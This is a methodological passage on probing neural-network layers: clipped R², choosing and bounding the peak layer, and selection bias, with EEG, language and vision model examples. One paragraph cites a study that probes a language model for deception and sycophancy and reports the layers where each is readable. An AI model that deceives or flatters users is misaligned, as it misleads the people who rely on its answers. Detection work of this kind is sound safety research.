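R² cannot exceed 1 but has no lower limit, so one badly predicted dimension can dominate the average. If layer B's third score were −6 instead of −0.60, the layer's plain average would be −1.67, which would hide the two readable dimensions. We learn little about how readable the third dimension is from the difference between −0.60 and −6, since the constant would have been a better prediction in either case. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* sets negative scores to zero before averaging over voxels so that differences on noisy voxels do not dominate.

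With an infinite ridge penalty, a probe always predicts the training mean, so its R² measured against that mean is exactly 0. Clipping a dimension's negative R² to 0 therefore gives the score a researcher would get by seeing the probe fail on that dimension and predicting the mean instead. A wider penalty grid, with a separate λ for each dimension, would often bring a score of −0.60 closer to zero without clipping.

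But the researcher should decide which dimensions to predict with the mean before seeing the test data. They could fairly make that choice on the validation set, then score the resulting predictions on the test set without clipping. The EEG audit clips its test scores too, which amounts to choosing the mean for a dimension after seeing its test result.

### The upward bias

Clipping removes the negative errors in a score and keeps the positive ones. Suppose a dimension's true score is zero, and its estimate X has a normal error with standard deviation s. Half the time X is negative and clipping replaces it with zero. The average of the clipped estimate is therefore

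E[max(0, X)] = ∫₀^∞ x · e^(−x²/2s²) / (s√(2π)) dx = s/√(2π) ≈ 0.40s

Averaging over more dimensions does not lower the expected score when the scores are clipped. Each of the six dimensions has an expected score of 0.40s, so their average does too. Independent errors in the six dimensions would partly cancel if the scores were not clipped.

The bias from clipping shrinks quickly as a dimension becomes more readable, because its estimated score falls below zero less often. The bias is about 0.08s for a true score of s, and under 0.01s for a true score of 2s. Clipping therefore raises weak scores relative to strong ones, and noisy scores relative to precise ones.

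Okada (2016), in *Negative estimate of variance-accounted-for effect size*, measured the effect in a closely related setting by simulating experiments with four groups in which group membership truly explained 1% of the variance. With 20 participants in total, more than half of the bias-corrected estimates were negative. Setting those to zero raised the average estimate to almost six times the true value. The average was still about three times the true value with 40 participants and 1.9 times with 80. Okada recommends reporting negative estimates as they are, partly because readers otherwise cannot tell whether a reported zero was originally a negative number.

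Meta-analysts have the same problem when they estimate how much studies disagree. *A comparison of seven random-effects models for meta-analyses* notes that if an estimator is unbiased, setting its negative estimates to zero inevitably biases it upwards.

Overfitting usually puts the true score of a probe for an unreadable property below zero, so the clipped score averages less than 0.40s. That average still overestimates how well that particular probe predicts.

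### Small validation sets and matched controls

The standard deviation s is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of scored rows. If s is 0.10 on TUSL's 86 validation rows, the clipped score of a dimension with a true score of zero averages 0.04. On 9,360 independent rows, s would be about 0.01 and the average 0.004. The audit's minimum score for calling a feature encoded is 0.04 on every dataset. Under these assumptions, clipping alone would raise the average score of a feature with a true score of zero to that minimum on TUSL, but the average would stay far below it on the sleep data.

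Besides applying that threshold, the audit fits two control probes for each feature, one to training targets shuffled among the rows and one to random normal numbers with the same number of columns. The feature's score must exceed both control scores by at least 0.01. The controls use the same procedure for choosing λ and the same clipping. Without matched clipping, a clipped score in the TUSL example would exceed an unclipped control's by about 0.04 even if the feature had no signal. When both are clipped, the scores of a feature without signal and its controls rise by about the same amount.

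Matching removes the average advantage but not the noise. With s = 0.10 and six independent dimensions, the clipped average of a worthless feature has a standard deviation of about 0.024, so a margin of 0.01 is less than half a standard deviation. The six summaries of the same electrodes surely correlate, which makes the average noisier. On the sleep data, the same margin would be about four standard deviations if the rows and dimensions were independent. A fixed margin is therefore a much weaker test on the small dataset. A margin set in standard errors, or many shuffled controls instead of one, would be fairer.

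### The 0.90 dominance rule

For features with several dimensions, the audit also limits the highest single score to at most 0.90 of the total positive R². The stated purpose is to prevent one dominant dimension from accounting for the entire signal.

Layer B passes because the larger of its two positive scores, 0.80 and 0.20, is only 0.80 of their total. The rule ignores negative scores, so the layer would still pass if the −0.60 were −6. If the second dimension scored 0.05 instead of 0.20, the share would be 0.80/0.85 = 0.94 and the layer would fail. The rule therefore rejects features with only one readable dimension, but a second dimension with a ninth of the first one's score is enough to pass, regardless of the other scores.

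The clipping bias also affects this rule, making it more lenient when the scores are noisier. Suppose a feature has six dimensions, one with a true score of 0.80 and five with true scores of zero. On TUSL, with s = 0.10, the other five contribute about 0.04 each after clipping, so the total is around 1.00, the nonzero dimension's share is 0.80, and the feature passes. On the sleep data, the other five contribute about 0.02 altogether, so the share is 0.98 and the feature fails.

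The rule also would not undo the switch from layer A to layer B, because the audit applies it as a condition for calling a feature encoded, not as part of the score that ranks the layers. A researcher who wants to avoid such switches could rank layers by their median score across dimensions instead. The median is 0.30 at layer A and 0.20 at layer B, and layer B's median would stay the same if its worst score fell to −6.

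### R² against correlation

Many studies report correlations instead, as is common in work that predicts brain activity from a network. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) averages correlations over five test folds, and *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) gives each voxel the correlation from its best layer.

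Pearson correlation measures how closely predictions and true values follow a straight line, whatever its slope and offset. Its relation to R² is exact. Let r be the correlation, g the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the true values, and b the difference between their means in standard deviations of the true values. Against the test mean,

R² = r² − (r − g)² − b²

The second term is how much R² drops because the predictions have the wrong spread, and the third is how much it drops because they are too high or too low overall. Both are zero for a perfectly calibrated probe, so R² can be at most r². With r = 0.8 and no offset, R² is 0.64 if g is 0.8, falls to 0.28 if the penalty has shrunk the predictions to g = 0.2, and is 0 if g is 1.6. In the scikit-learn example, the reversed predictions have r = −1 and g = 1, so r² is 1 while R² is −3.

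Explained variance, another common score, leaves out only the offset term b². The scikit-learn documentation for *sklearn.metrics.explained_variance_score* says R² is usually preferable for that reason.

Spearman correlation uses only the rank order. Gurnee and Tegmark report both R² and Spearman correlation for their probes of places and dates. When they fitted probes to only the first few principal components of the activations, Spearman correlation rose much faster than R² as they added components, so R² alone would not have shown the early part of that rise. They conclude that the models represent space and time explicitly in the leading components, and that the probe needs more parameters to convert the models' coordinates into degrees or years.

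Whether the score should ignore scale depends on its purpose. If the purpose is to test whether a layer puts inputs in the right order, correlation is useful because it ignores a wrong offset in a new group of people. Correlation also cannot fall below −1, which limits how much one failing dimension can lower the average. But a probe meant to predict actual values has failed if the values are wrong. *Assessing the accuracy of predictive models for numerical data* rejects both r and r² as measures of accuracy for this reason. *Establishment of best practices for evidence for prediction* also advises against correlation for regression. It recommends computing R² from sums of squares, not by squaring a correlation, and reporting several measures.

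### What to report for each dimension

It is most useful to publish the unclipped held-out R² of every dimension at every layer, with its standard error, the number of scored rows and the mean used as the baseline. Readers can compute a clipped or weighted average from these numbers but can't recover them from the average. Reporting the Pearson correlation beside each R² also lets readers distinguish a dimension that the probe cannot read (both near zero) from one that it predicts on the wrong scale (high correlation, low or negative R²).

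For the layer curve, the plain average of R² is a sensible default, provided the penalty grid is wide enough that no dimension fails badly. A researcher who prefers to clip should report the plain average next to the clipped one, along with the number of dimensions below zero. When the two curves peak at different layers, as in the example of layers A and B, the per-dimension scores will usually show why, and plotting a separate curve for each dimension may be better than choosing one peak layer for all of them.

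## How is the peak layer chosen, and how precisely is it known?

Researchers usually take the peak to be the layer whose probe scores highest on the validation data. Nearby layers often score almost as high, so a slightly different dataset can move the peak by several layers while barely changing the scores.

### Plateaus, humps and early peaks

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fitted probes to the language models Llama-2 and Pythia and found that the scores for places and dates improved smoothly through the first half of the layers, then reached a plateau. At 60% of the depth of Llama-2-70B, R² was 0.911 for the coordinates of places around the world, 0.835 for the death years of historical figures and 0.359 for places in New York City. When they compared linear with nonlinear probes, they used this 60% depth for every model and dataset instead of finding each curve's maximum. This choice makes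 little difference on a plateau because the later layers all give about the same scores, so the most informative part of the curve is where the rise ends.

Other curves peak in the middle. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of three language models on 32 tasks from a standard benchmark for text embeddings (vectors that summarise a text). In nearly every task, some intermediate layer outperformed the last. The average improvement was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often near mid-depth. The proposed explanation is that middle layers have discarded low-level noise but have not yet compressed away too much information. The mid-depth peak is in an average over many tasks, though, so a particular property may still peak elsewhere.

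Some peaks come very early. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, probed every layer of the small language models GPT-2 Small and BERT-base for the gender, race, religion or age group that a sentence mentions. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). When every sentence contained an explicit marker, such as "he" or "she", the AUC was close to 1 at every layer, so it hardly mattered which layer had the highest AUC.

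When only 30% of the sentences had a marker, the last layer was never the best, and layer 1 or 2 was best in five of the eight combinations of model and attribute. Hai and Li's explanation is that the signal depends on particular words, which early layers represent most directly. The best layer beat the last by 0.9 to 6.0 points of AUC. With 300 sentences split evenly between two classes, a chance-level AUC has a standard error of about 3.3 points. Errors at different layers partly cancel when the layers are compared, but the smaller gaps could still be noise.

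Early layers also do well at predicting how long people look at each word. *Probing for Reading Times* (2026) predicts reading times in milliseconds from a language model's activations, using regularised linear regression and ten-fold cross-validation. The usual predictor is surprisal, the negative log of the probability that the model gives a word in its context. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) cites a finding by Tsipidi and colleagues that early-layer activations are better than surprisal at predicting first-pass measures, which cover the reader's first visit to a word.

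A high score at an early layer can also come from the choice of token. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) probed a vision-language model for the emotion in a photograph, with four possible classes. At layer 0, accuracy was 0.250 at the last token of the prompt, exactly chance, but 0.661 at the first token of the model's answer, because that token reveals the answer the model is giving. A researcher who probed only at that token might have concluded that the network encodes emotion at layer 0.

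### Distribution shift and the module probed

In vision models, Skean and colleagues found a mid-depth peak only in a model trained autoregressively (to predict the next piece of an image from the earlier ones), and concluded that this training creates the peak. Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by layer, module by module*, offer another explanation. The earlier vision tests used ImageNet, which was also in the models' pretraining data. On less familiar images, a vision transformer without autoregressive training can also peak in the middle.

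Odonnat and colleagues probed a vision transformer with 86 million parameters on 11 image datasets, before and after fine-tuning it on each one. After fine-tuning, the last layers gave the best scores. Before fine-tuning, the last layers did worse the more a dataset seemed to differ from the pretraining images. The researchers had no direct measure of that difference, so they ranked the datasets by the fine-tuned network's accuracy, which partly reflects how hard each dataset is.

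In a larger study from the same group, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to ordinary photographs and tested them on versions corrupted by effects such as noise, blur and snow, at three levels of severity. This test is cleaner because the classes stayed the same and only the corruption changed. The best layer moved earlier as the corruption became more severe. Because the probes were not trained on corrupted images, the best layer here is the one whose probe transfers best, which may differ from the layer where a probe fitted to corrupted images would do best.

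The best depth also depends on where in a layer the researcher takes the activation. A transformer layer contains several modules, including attention, which moves information between tokens, and a feedforward network, which processes each token separately. Researchers usually probe the running total at the end of the layer. In the 11-dataset study, Odonnat and colleagues compared eight places within each layer, taking the best depth for each. The feedforward network's hidden units gave the highest accuracy on seven datasets and the lowest on three of the easier ones. Their accuracy was 63.35% on images with speckle noise, compared with 59.80% for the running total. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was 85.30%, compared with 92.07% for the running total.

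In the larger study, the hidden units were the best place to probe in 64.8% of 270 combinations of vision model and dataset, and the running total was best in 5.9%. The study picked these winners on test data, so the percentages describe its results but are not unbiased estimates of what a researcher would gain. Probes on the hidden units also have more inputs, because the hidden units outnumber the entries in the running total, by four to one in the 86-million-parameter model. But the low scores on easier datasets show that the number of inputs alone does not determine the best place to probe.

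A peak layer is therefore specific to a dataset, a token and a module. Readers need to know all three to reproduce a result such as "this network encodes the property at layer 8."

### The EEG audit's encoding protocol

*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* searches for peak layers in 945 units. Each unit combines one of 63 features, one of three networks (CSBrain, CBraMod or LaBraM) and one of five clinical tasks: detecting depression, detecting stress, detecting seizures, classifying seizure types, or staging sleep.

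The 63 features belong to six families, which describe the shape of the wave, the power in different frequency bands, how that power varies over time, the complexity of the signal, the coupling between frequencies, and the relations between channels. Forty-nine are computed separately for each channel and then summarised, and the other 14 describe all the channels together.

For each unit, the audit fits a ridge probe at each of the 12 layers with each of the four penalties, which makes 48 probes per unit and 45,360 in total, excluding controls. At each layer, it keeps the penalty with the highest clipped R² on the validation data. The peak is the layer with the highest of these 12 scores.

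A unit counts as encoded if its validation scores pass four gates:

- The peak score is at least 0.04.
- The peak score exceeds both control scores by at least 0.01.
- The peak score exceeds the second-best layer's score by at least 0.002.
- A feature with several dimensions also passes the 0.90 dominance rule.

Of the 945 units, 847 (89.6%) passed. Each of the 63 features passed in at least one combination of network and task. The probes predicted the frequency features best, with a median R² between 0.7 and 0.85 in every combination. Features that describe coupling between frequencies or relations between channels had moderate scores in most combinations. In CSBrain and CBraMod, most peaks fell in the lower to middle layers, while in LaBraM they were spread over a wider range. The same feature could peak at different depths in the three networks.

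The high pass rate is good evidence that most of these features are linearly readable somewhere in the networks. The evidence about where they are most readable is weaker, because the third gate is a poor test of whether a peak is real.

### Two equally good layers

Suppose a linear probe predicts a feature with an R² of 0.90 at both layer 5 and layer 6, and less well everywhere else. The audit counts this feature as not encoded, even though it is plainly readable, because the two best layers tie. Another feature with an R² of 0.05 at one layer and 0.04 at the next passes the same test.

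The audit's main text defines encoding by the first two gates alone, and its appendix adds the other two. The third gate is probably there because the audit later intervenes on the network at the peak layer, so it needs a single layer. A tie-breaking rule would meet that need without calling tied features unencoded. Some of the 98 units that failed may therefore be readable features with flat curves. In LaBraM, however, all 63 features passed the gate on the seizure-detection data.

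The gate also behaves oddly as the amount of data changes. If two layers both have a true R² of 0.70, the normal-theory formula for a fixed probe gives each score a standard error of about 0.50/√m on m independent rows. Both layers are scored on the same rows, and neighbouring activations are similar, so their errors should be strongly correlated. With an assumed correlation of 0.95, the standard error of the difference is about 0.16/√m. The table shows how often two tied layers would differ by at least 0.002 by chance.

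| Validation rows | Standard error of one score | Standard error of the difference | Chance that the tie passes the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 (TUSL) | 0.054 | 0.017 | 91% |
| 9,360 (sleep, if independent) | 0.005 | 0.0016 | 22% |

On the small dataset, noise usually separates the tied layers' scores by enough for the feature to pass. The large dataset gives more precise scores, which are nearly equal across those layers, so the feature usually fails, and with unlimited data it would always fail. A test of whether a property is encoded should become more likely to detect a readable property with more data, but this gate becomes less likely to do so when layers are tied.

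A longer plateau makes failure even more likely. Under the same assumptions, if all 12 layers were tied, the top-scoring layer would lead the next by an average of only about 0.0006 on the sleep data. On TUSL, the average lead would be about 0.006, three times what the gate requires.

Passing the gate doesn't locate the peak precisely either. Near a smooth maximum, the score falls roughly with the square of the distance from the peak. If it is 0.002 lower one layer away, it is about 0.008 lower at two layers and 0.018 lower at three. On TUSL, the standard error of the difference is 0.017, so the true peak could easily be anywhere within three layers of the measured peak.

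By the same reasoning, a fixed gap is harder to reach in deeper networks. If a network had twice as many layers and a curve of the same overall shape, neighbouring layers would be half as far apart on the curve, and the peak layer's lead over its nearest neighbour would be a quarter as large.

A better procedure would use the probe's score and the controls to decide whether a property is encoded, then report its location separately, with the uncertainty. If a later experiment needs a single layer, the researcher can choose a tie-breaking rule in advance.

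### Fifty splits, eight winners

Repeating the choice of layer on different parts of the data shows how uncertain a peak can be. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave 444 programming tasks to Qwen3-4B, a language model with 36 layers. A probe used the activation at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the model's first attempt would pass the tests.

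Di Cicco split the tasks at random 50 times, with 80% for training and 20% for testing, and used five-fold cross-validation within each training set to choose the layer and the penalty together. The table shows how many times each layer was chosen and its average cross-validated AUC in a separate sweep of 50 splits.

| Layer | Times chosen | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 13 | 0.877 |
| 30 | 16 | 0.878 |
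| 31 | 4 | 0.876 |
| 32 | 3 | 0.876 |
| 33 | 8 | 0.877 |
| 34 | 2 | 0.875 |
| 35 | 2 | 0.873 |
| 36 | 2 | 0.873 |

Layer 30 was best most often, in 16 of the 50 splits. Layer 29 was best in 13, and every layer was best in at least two. The scores of the best and worst layers differ by 0.005. The test AUC of the whole procedure was 0.881 (95% interval ±0.008). The data therefore show much more clearly that correctness is readable than which layer is best for reading it. On this curve the best layer leads the runner-up by 0.001, so a rule requiring a gap of 0.002, applied to AUC, would have rejected the property.

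The winning layer would probably vary more with new tasks, because the 50 training sets all come from the same 444 tasks and overlap heavily. The averages of random 80% subsets of one dataset vary only half as much as the averages of fresh datasets of the full size. Choosing a layer is more complicated than taking an average, but the overlap should still make the choice look more stable than it is.

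The peak may also lie outside the layers that Di Cicco examined. The study saved activations only from layers 29 to 36, on the grounds that high-level properties tend to become easier to read with depth. The two earliest of these layers won 29 of the 50 splits, so the natural next step is to extend the search to earlier layers. All 16 wins for layer 30 came with the strongest penalty available, so testing a wider range of penalties might also change the ranking.

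Changing the procedure can move the peak even with the same network. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, trained probes to detect tokens that a language model would predict badly, beyond what the model's own confidence reveals. The standard procedure swept the layers with one random seed to select a few candidates, then chose between them by their average score over seven other seeds. In the 12-layer GPT-2, this put the peak at layer 8, with a score of 0.288, while a separate run with 20 seeds put it at layer 11, with a score of 0.282.

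These scores are partial rank correlations, and they differ by just 0.006. Across the models tested, the top three layers differed by less than 0.015, and in Mistral 7B by only 0.0006. Carmichael therefore argues that choosing any of the three would not change the comparisons between models. That seems right for comparing scores, but moving the peak from layer 8 to layer 11 of 12 would greatly change a claim about depth.

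Repeated seeds can also give a false sense of precision. The 20 seeds varied only the probe's random starting weights and gave a 95% interval of 0.2817 to 0.2827 for the average score. As Carmichael notes, this interval leaves out uncertainty from the choice of data. A ridge probe has a unique solution and no random start, so rerunning it on the same data would show no variation, and the researcher has to vary the data to estimate the uncertainty.

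### Rules for choosing a layer

Several rules can replace the highest score, and they give different answers because they answer different questions. Consider a 12-layer network with these validation scores:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.700 | 0.701 | 0.698 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

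If there are about 175 independent validation rows, the difference between two layers near the top has a standard error of about 0.012, under the same assumptions as before.

| Rule | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Highest validation score | layer 8 | Which layer should we use to predict the property? |
| Earliest layer within one standard error of the best | layer 6 | By what depth is the property about as readable as it gets? |
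| Contiguous band within one standard error of the best | layers 6–10 | Over what range is it about equally readable? |
| Score-weighted mean depth | 7.0 | Is readability concentrated earlier or later than in another curve? |
| Bootstrap frequencies | a share of wins for each layer | How much does the winner depend on the sample? |

Choosing the layer with the highest validation score is sensible for someone who only wants an accurate probe. If layer 7 is really slightly better than layer 8, choosing layer 8 loses almost no accuracy. The winning validation score is biased upwards, but this does not make the layer a bad choice.

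The one-standard-error rule comes from model selection, where statisticians use it to choose the simplest model that performs close to the best. Here the earliest layer replaces the simplest model. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* uses a stricter version, which selects the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated score. For deception in a 32-layer model, the AUC was at least 0.996 from layer 11 to layer 20 and exactly 1.000 at layers 12 and 13, so the rule selected layer 12. A tolerance of 0.004 would have selected layer 11.

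The same rule selected layer 19 for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and layer 20 for recognising high-stakes situations. The paper suggests that more complex behaviours become readable at later layers, which is plausible. But deception was still almost perfectly readable at layer 20, so the choice of layer 12 does not show that the model represents deception only there.

The layer selected by the one-standard-error rule can depend on the size of the dataset. If the example curve came from 9,360 independent rows, the standard error would fall to 0.0016 and the rule would select layer 7 instead of layer 6, even with the same network and scores. A fixed tolerance, such as choosing the earliest layer to reach 95% of the peak score, would select layer 5 regardless of the number of rows. This makes it better for comparing datasets of different sizes, provided each is large enough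 to estimate the curve well.

A contiguous band suits researchers who plan to study or change several neighbouring layers together. Zhou takes the eight layers with the highest validation scores and keeps the longest unbroken run among them, which must contain at least three layers. In a 28-layer model, this gave layers 22 to 24. A curve with a single peak would have given a run of eight, so the other five top layers must have been scattered, which suggests a bumpy curve. With 280 validation images and an accuracy between 50% and 85%, each score has a standard error of 2 to 3 percentage points, so some of the bumps could well be noise. Ranking the layers also discards the size of the differences between their scores. A band of all the layers that score close to the best uses those differences, and it is wider when the data cannot separate the layers.

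The score-weighted mean depth uses the whole curve. If layer l has score s(l), it is

Σ l · s(l) / Σ s(l)

*The Depth of a Prediction* describes a measure of this kind by Hayakawa and Saggion (2026). They average the layer numbers, weighting each layer by how much its surprisal improves the prediction of reading times. They use this average to compare groups of second-language readers and different eye-movement measures.

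This mean is very stable. Lowering the score of layer 8 by 0.01 moves the peak in the example to layer 7 but moves the mean depth by only about 0.001 layers. However, the mean also changes little when the curve's shape changes a lot. A completely flat curve would have a mean depth of 6.5, and the example curve, which more than doubles between layers 1 and 7, has a mean of 7.0. A curve with one hump near the start and another near the end could have a mean in the middle, where the property is least readable. So the mean is useful for comparing curves of similar shape but is a poor way to choose a layer to probe.

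The most direct way to show uncertainty about the peak layer is to report how often each layer scores best across bootstrap samples. The researcher draws a new validation set from the existing one with replacement, scores every layer on it, records the best layer, and repeats this many times. Using the same draw for every layer cancels the errors that the layers share. If the rows come in groups, such as all the recordings of one person, the draw should take whole groups.

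This version keeps the fitted probes fixed, so it leaves out the uncertainty from the training data. Refitting the probes on resampled training rows would include it but take more computation. All copies of a resampled row must stay on the same side of any further split, or the probe will be tested on rows it was trained on. With either method, a layer's share of wins is not the probability that it is the best layer. When layers are nearly tied, the shares mostly show that the data are not enough to distinguish them.

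The EEG audit already draws 128 bootstrap resamples of the test rows for its intervention experiments. Resampling the validation rows the same way would show which of its 847 peaks are stable. Peaks can also be compared across tasks. The audit trains only a small output layer for each task and leaves the 12 layers unchanged, so if the same feature peaks at different layers of the same network on different tasks, the cause must be the data or noise.

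Two other rules choose a layer without a labelled search on each new dataset. For language models, Odonnat and colleagues propose always probing the normalised input to the feedforward network at 60% of the depth. On average, this recovered 86% of the improvement that the best combination of layer and module gave over the usual final-layer probe. Skean and colleagues choose the layer with the lowest prompt entropy, a measure of how widely the token vectors within a prompt are spread, and report improvements of 5% to 10% over the final layer in autoregressive language models. Both rules can give a good general-purpose layer when labels are scarce, but they can't locate a particular property, because the first gives the same depth for every property and the second does not use the property's values.

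## How much does picking the best layer inflate the result?

A layer can have the highest validation score because the property is most readable there, or because of chance in the validation sample. Usually both contribute, so the selected layer's score is too high on average. The excess is usually too small to matter with thousands of independent validation rows, but with fewer than a hundred it can be larger than the real differences between layers.

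### Why the largest of several scores is too high

Suppose all m layers have the same true score, and each measured score has an independent normal error with standard deviation s. In units of s, the largest of the m errors averages

c(m) = ∫ x · m φ(x) Φ(x)^(m−1) dx

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal error is below x. The part after x· is the density of the largest error: one of the m errors equals x, and the other m − 1 are below it. For 12 layers c is 1.63, so with s = 0.02 the best score exceeds the true score by about 0.033 on average. No single layer's score is biased. The bias comes from choosing the highest.

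Real layers share much of their error, as in the earlier example of two tied layers. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, we can split each error into a common part with variance ρs² and a separate part with variance (1 − ρ)s². The common part shifts every score equally, so it doesn't affect which layer scores highest, and its mean is zero. The excess therefore comes only from the separate part and equals c(m) · s · √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.9, the excess for 12 layers falls from 0.033 to 0.010.

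| Equally good candidates | c(m) | Excess, independent errors (s = 0.02) | Excess, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.021 | 0.007 |
| 12 | 1.63 | 0.033 | 0.010 |
| 24 | 1.95 | 0.039 | 0.012 |
| 48 | 2.23 | 0.045 | 0.014 |

Picking the best layer inflates the result most when the top layers tie, so a plateau inflates the peak score more than a sharp peak does. Take two layers whose true scores differ by g, and let d be the standard deviation of the difference between their errors. On average, the chosen layer's measured score exceeds its true score by d · φ(g/d), where φ is the standard normal density. If the errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.02, the excess is 0.011 when the layers tie and 0.001 when one is better by 0.06.

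If 12 layers all have a true R² of 0.70 and their errors are correlated at 0.95, picking the best one would inflate R² by about 0.020 on the 86 validation rows of TUSL, one of the two EEG datasets from the previous section, and by about 0.002 on 9,360 independent rows. The inflation halves each time the number of rows quadruples.

*Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* (Varma and Simon, 2006) gives a simpler argument that does not need normal errors. Suppose K candidates have the same true performance, and their estimates are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low. The highest estimate is then too high with probability 1 − (1/2)^K, which is 99.98% for 12 candidates. If the errors are instead normal and correlated at 0.9, the probability for 12 candidates is only about 70%.

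They also measured the bias on simulated data with no signal. Each dataset had 40 samples in two classes and 6,000 random features, so every classifier had a true error of 50%. They tuned two kinds of classifier by cross-validation, and the lowest error found averaged 37.8% for one kind and 41.7% for the other. In more than a fifth of the datasets, this estimate was over 20 percentage points too low.

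### Searching over layers and penalties together

Researchers who use a ridge probe usually choose a penalty as well as a layer. With 12 layers and four penalties there are 48 candidates, and if their errors were independent, the excess in the example would rise from 0.033 to 0.045. But probes at the same layer with different penalties tend to make similar predictions. If errors correlate at 0.99 within a layer and 0.9 between layers, the excess is about 0.012, compared with 0.010 for a search over layers alone.

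Searching over penalties as well as layers adds more bias when the penalties change the probe more. In *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?*, the four penalties hardly change the probe on the sleep data, so searching over them adds almost no bias. On TUSL they change it a lot and behave more like separate candidates. Choosing the best penalty at each layer and then the best layer gives the same winner as comparing all 48 scores at once, as long as the researcher uses the same score throughout.

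Searching over pooling rules, tokens and modules as well as layers increases the number of candidates. Comparing eight modules at each of 12 layers with four penalties makes 384 candidates, for which c is about 2.95. That is less than twice the value for 12 candidates, so even a large search inflates the result by a limited amount if the individual scores are precise.

A large search can also lead to a worse choice. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, compared two versions of kernel ridge regression, a nonlinear relative of the ridge probe. The simple version had one scale setting for all inputs, and the more flexible version had a separate setting for each input. On a heart-disease dataset with 13 inputs, the flexible version did better on the leave-one-out criterion used for tuning (37.0 against 42.6,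 where lower is better) but had a higher test error (22.8% against 16.7%). Over 13 datasets, the flexible version was significantly better on only one.

The size of the validation set also matters. Cawley and Talbot's chosen settings clustered around the best ones with 256 validation cases but scattered widely with 64, where some of the resulting models badly underfitted or overfitted the data. A search over 12 layers and four penalties is much coarser than tuning 13 continuous settings, so for probes the inflated score is probably a bigger problem than a poor choice of layer or penalty.

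### Validation score, test score and best test score

Suppose again that 12 layers all have a true R² of 0.70, with independent errors of 0.02 on both the validation and the test data. A researcher could report any of three numbers:

| Score | Average value |
|---|---|
| Validation score at the layer that won on validation data | 0.733 |
| Test score at that layer | 0.700 |
| Highest test score over all layers | 0.733 |

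The test score at the chosen layer is a fair estimate of how well that probe works, as long as the researcher didn't use the test data to choose the layer. This is true even if a probe at another layer would have done better, because the score only estimates the performance of the chosen probe.

The highest test score across layers is as optimistic as the winning validation score. Many papers plot test scores for every layer, which is good practice, and each point is a fair estimate for its own layer. But these plots also make it easy to quote only the highest score, which introduces the bias.

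Comparing the highest test score with the output layer's score is also unfair, because the maximum over all layers can never be lower than the output layer's score. With 12 equally good layers, an intermediate layer will score highest by chance 11 times out of 12.

### The effect in six EEG models

Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured the effect of using test data to choose the layer. They fitted logistic probes at every internal layer of five public networks and one of their own, each with pretrained and with random weights. With three datasets, this gave 36 combinations of network, weights and dataset. For each combination, they took the highest test score at any layer and subtracted the test score at the layer chosen on validation data.

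Choosing the layer on test data instead of validation data inflated the score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in one case. In nine of the 36 combinations, an intermediate layer chosen on test data beat the output layer, but one chosen on validation data fell more than 0.01 short. For the network LuMamba on an Alzheimer's dataset, the intermediate layer's margin over the output layer went from +0.006 to −0.139. In 11 combinations, an intermediate layer chosen on validation data still beat the output layer, so not every intermediate peak was an artefact.

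The average hides large differences between datasets. These means come from the differences that Jeon and colleagues list for each combination:

| Dataset | Validation windows | Test windows | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| APAVA (Alzheimer's disease) | 157 | 159 | 0.075 |
| BCI IV 2a (imagined movement, four classes) | 1,152 | 1,152 | 0.016 |
| Lee2019 (imagined movement, two classes) | 520 | 2,600 | 0.011 |

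About three-quarters of the total comes from APAVA. The median difference over all 36 combinations is 0.017, and the difference is zero in ten of them because both rules gave layers with equal scores. The overall mean mixes two metrics, since the scores are AUC on APAVA and Lee2019 and accuracy on BCI IV 2a.

The difference is not pure inflation. Let t be the layer with the highest test score and v the layer chosen on validation data. The difference between their test scores has three parts:

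(luck at t) + (true score at t − true score at v) − (luck at v)

The first part is the optimism from choosing on test data. The last part averages zero because v was chosen without the test data. The middle part is positive when the layer chosen on validation data really is worse than the one chosen on test data. In that case the lower number is a fair score for an unlucky choice, and the higher one may be closer to what the best layer can do.

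This middle part probably matters a lot on APAVA, where the 159 test windows come from just four people. The best layer for the people in the validation set may not be the best for those four, and luck also plays a bigger role than it would with 159 independent windows. If the windows were independent and evenly split between the classes, an AUC near 0.85 would have a standard error of about 0.03. Even picking the best of 12 layers with uncorrelated errors would then produce an excess of only about 0.05, far below the largest differences of 0.145 to 0.191.

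Choosing the layer on validation data can also make a comparison unstable. On APAVA, the pretrained network LUNA beat its random-weight version by 0.011 in one run and 0.104 in another, because nearly tied validation scores led to different layers. Choosing on test data gave an advantage of 0.040. The 0.104 is probably largely due to a poor choice of layer for the random network. The published differences between choosing on test data and choosing on validation data are 0.128 for that network and 0.062 for LUNA. A score can therefore be free of selection bias and still be too noisy to support a conclusion. Averaging the test scores of all the nearly tied layers would make such comparisons more stable.

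### Thresholds, controls and networks of different depth

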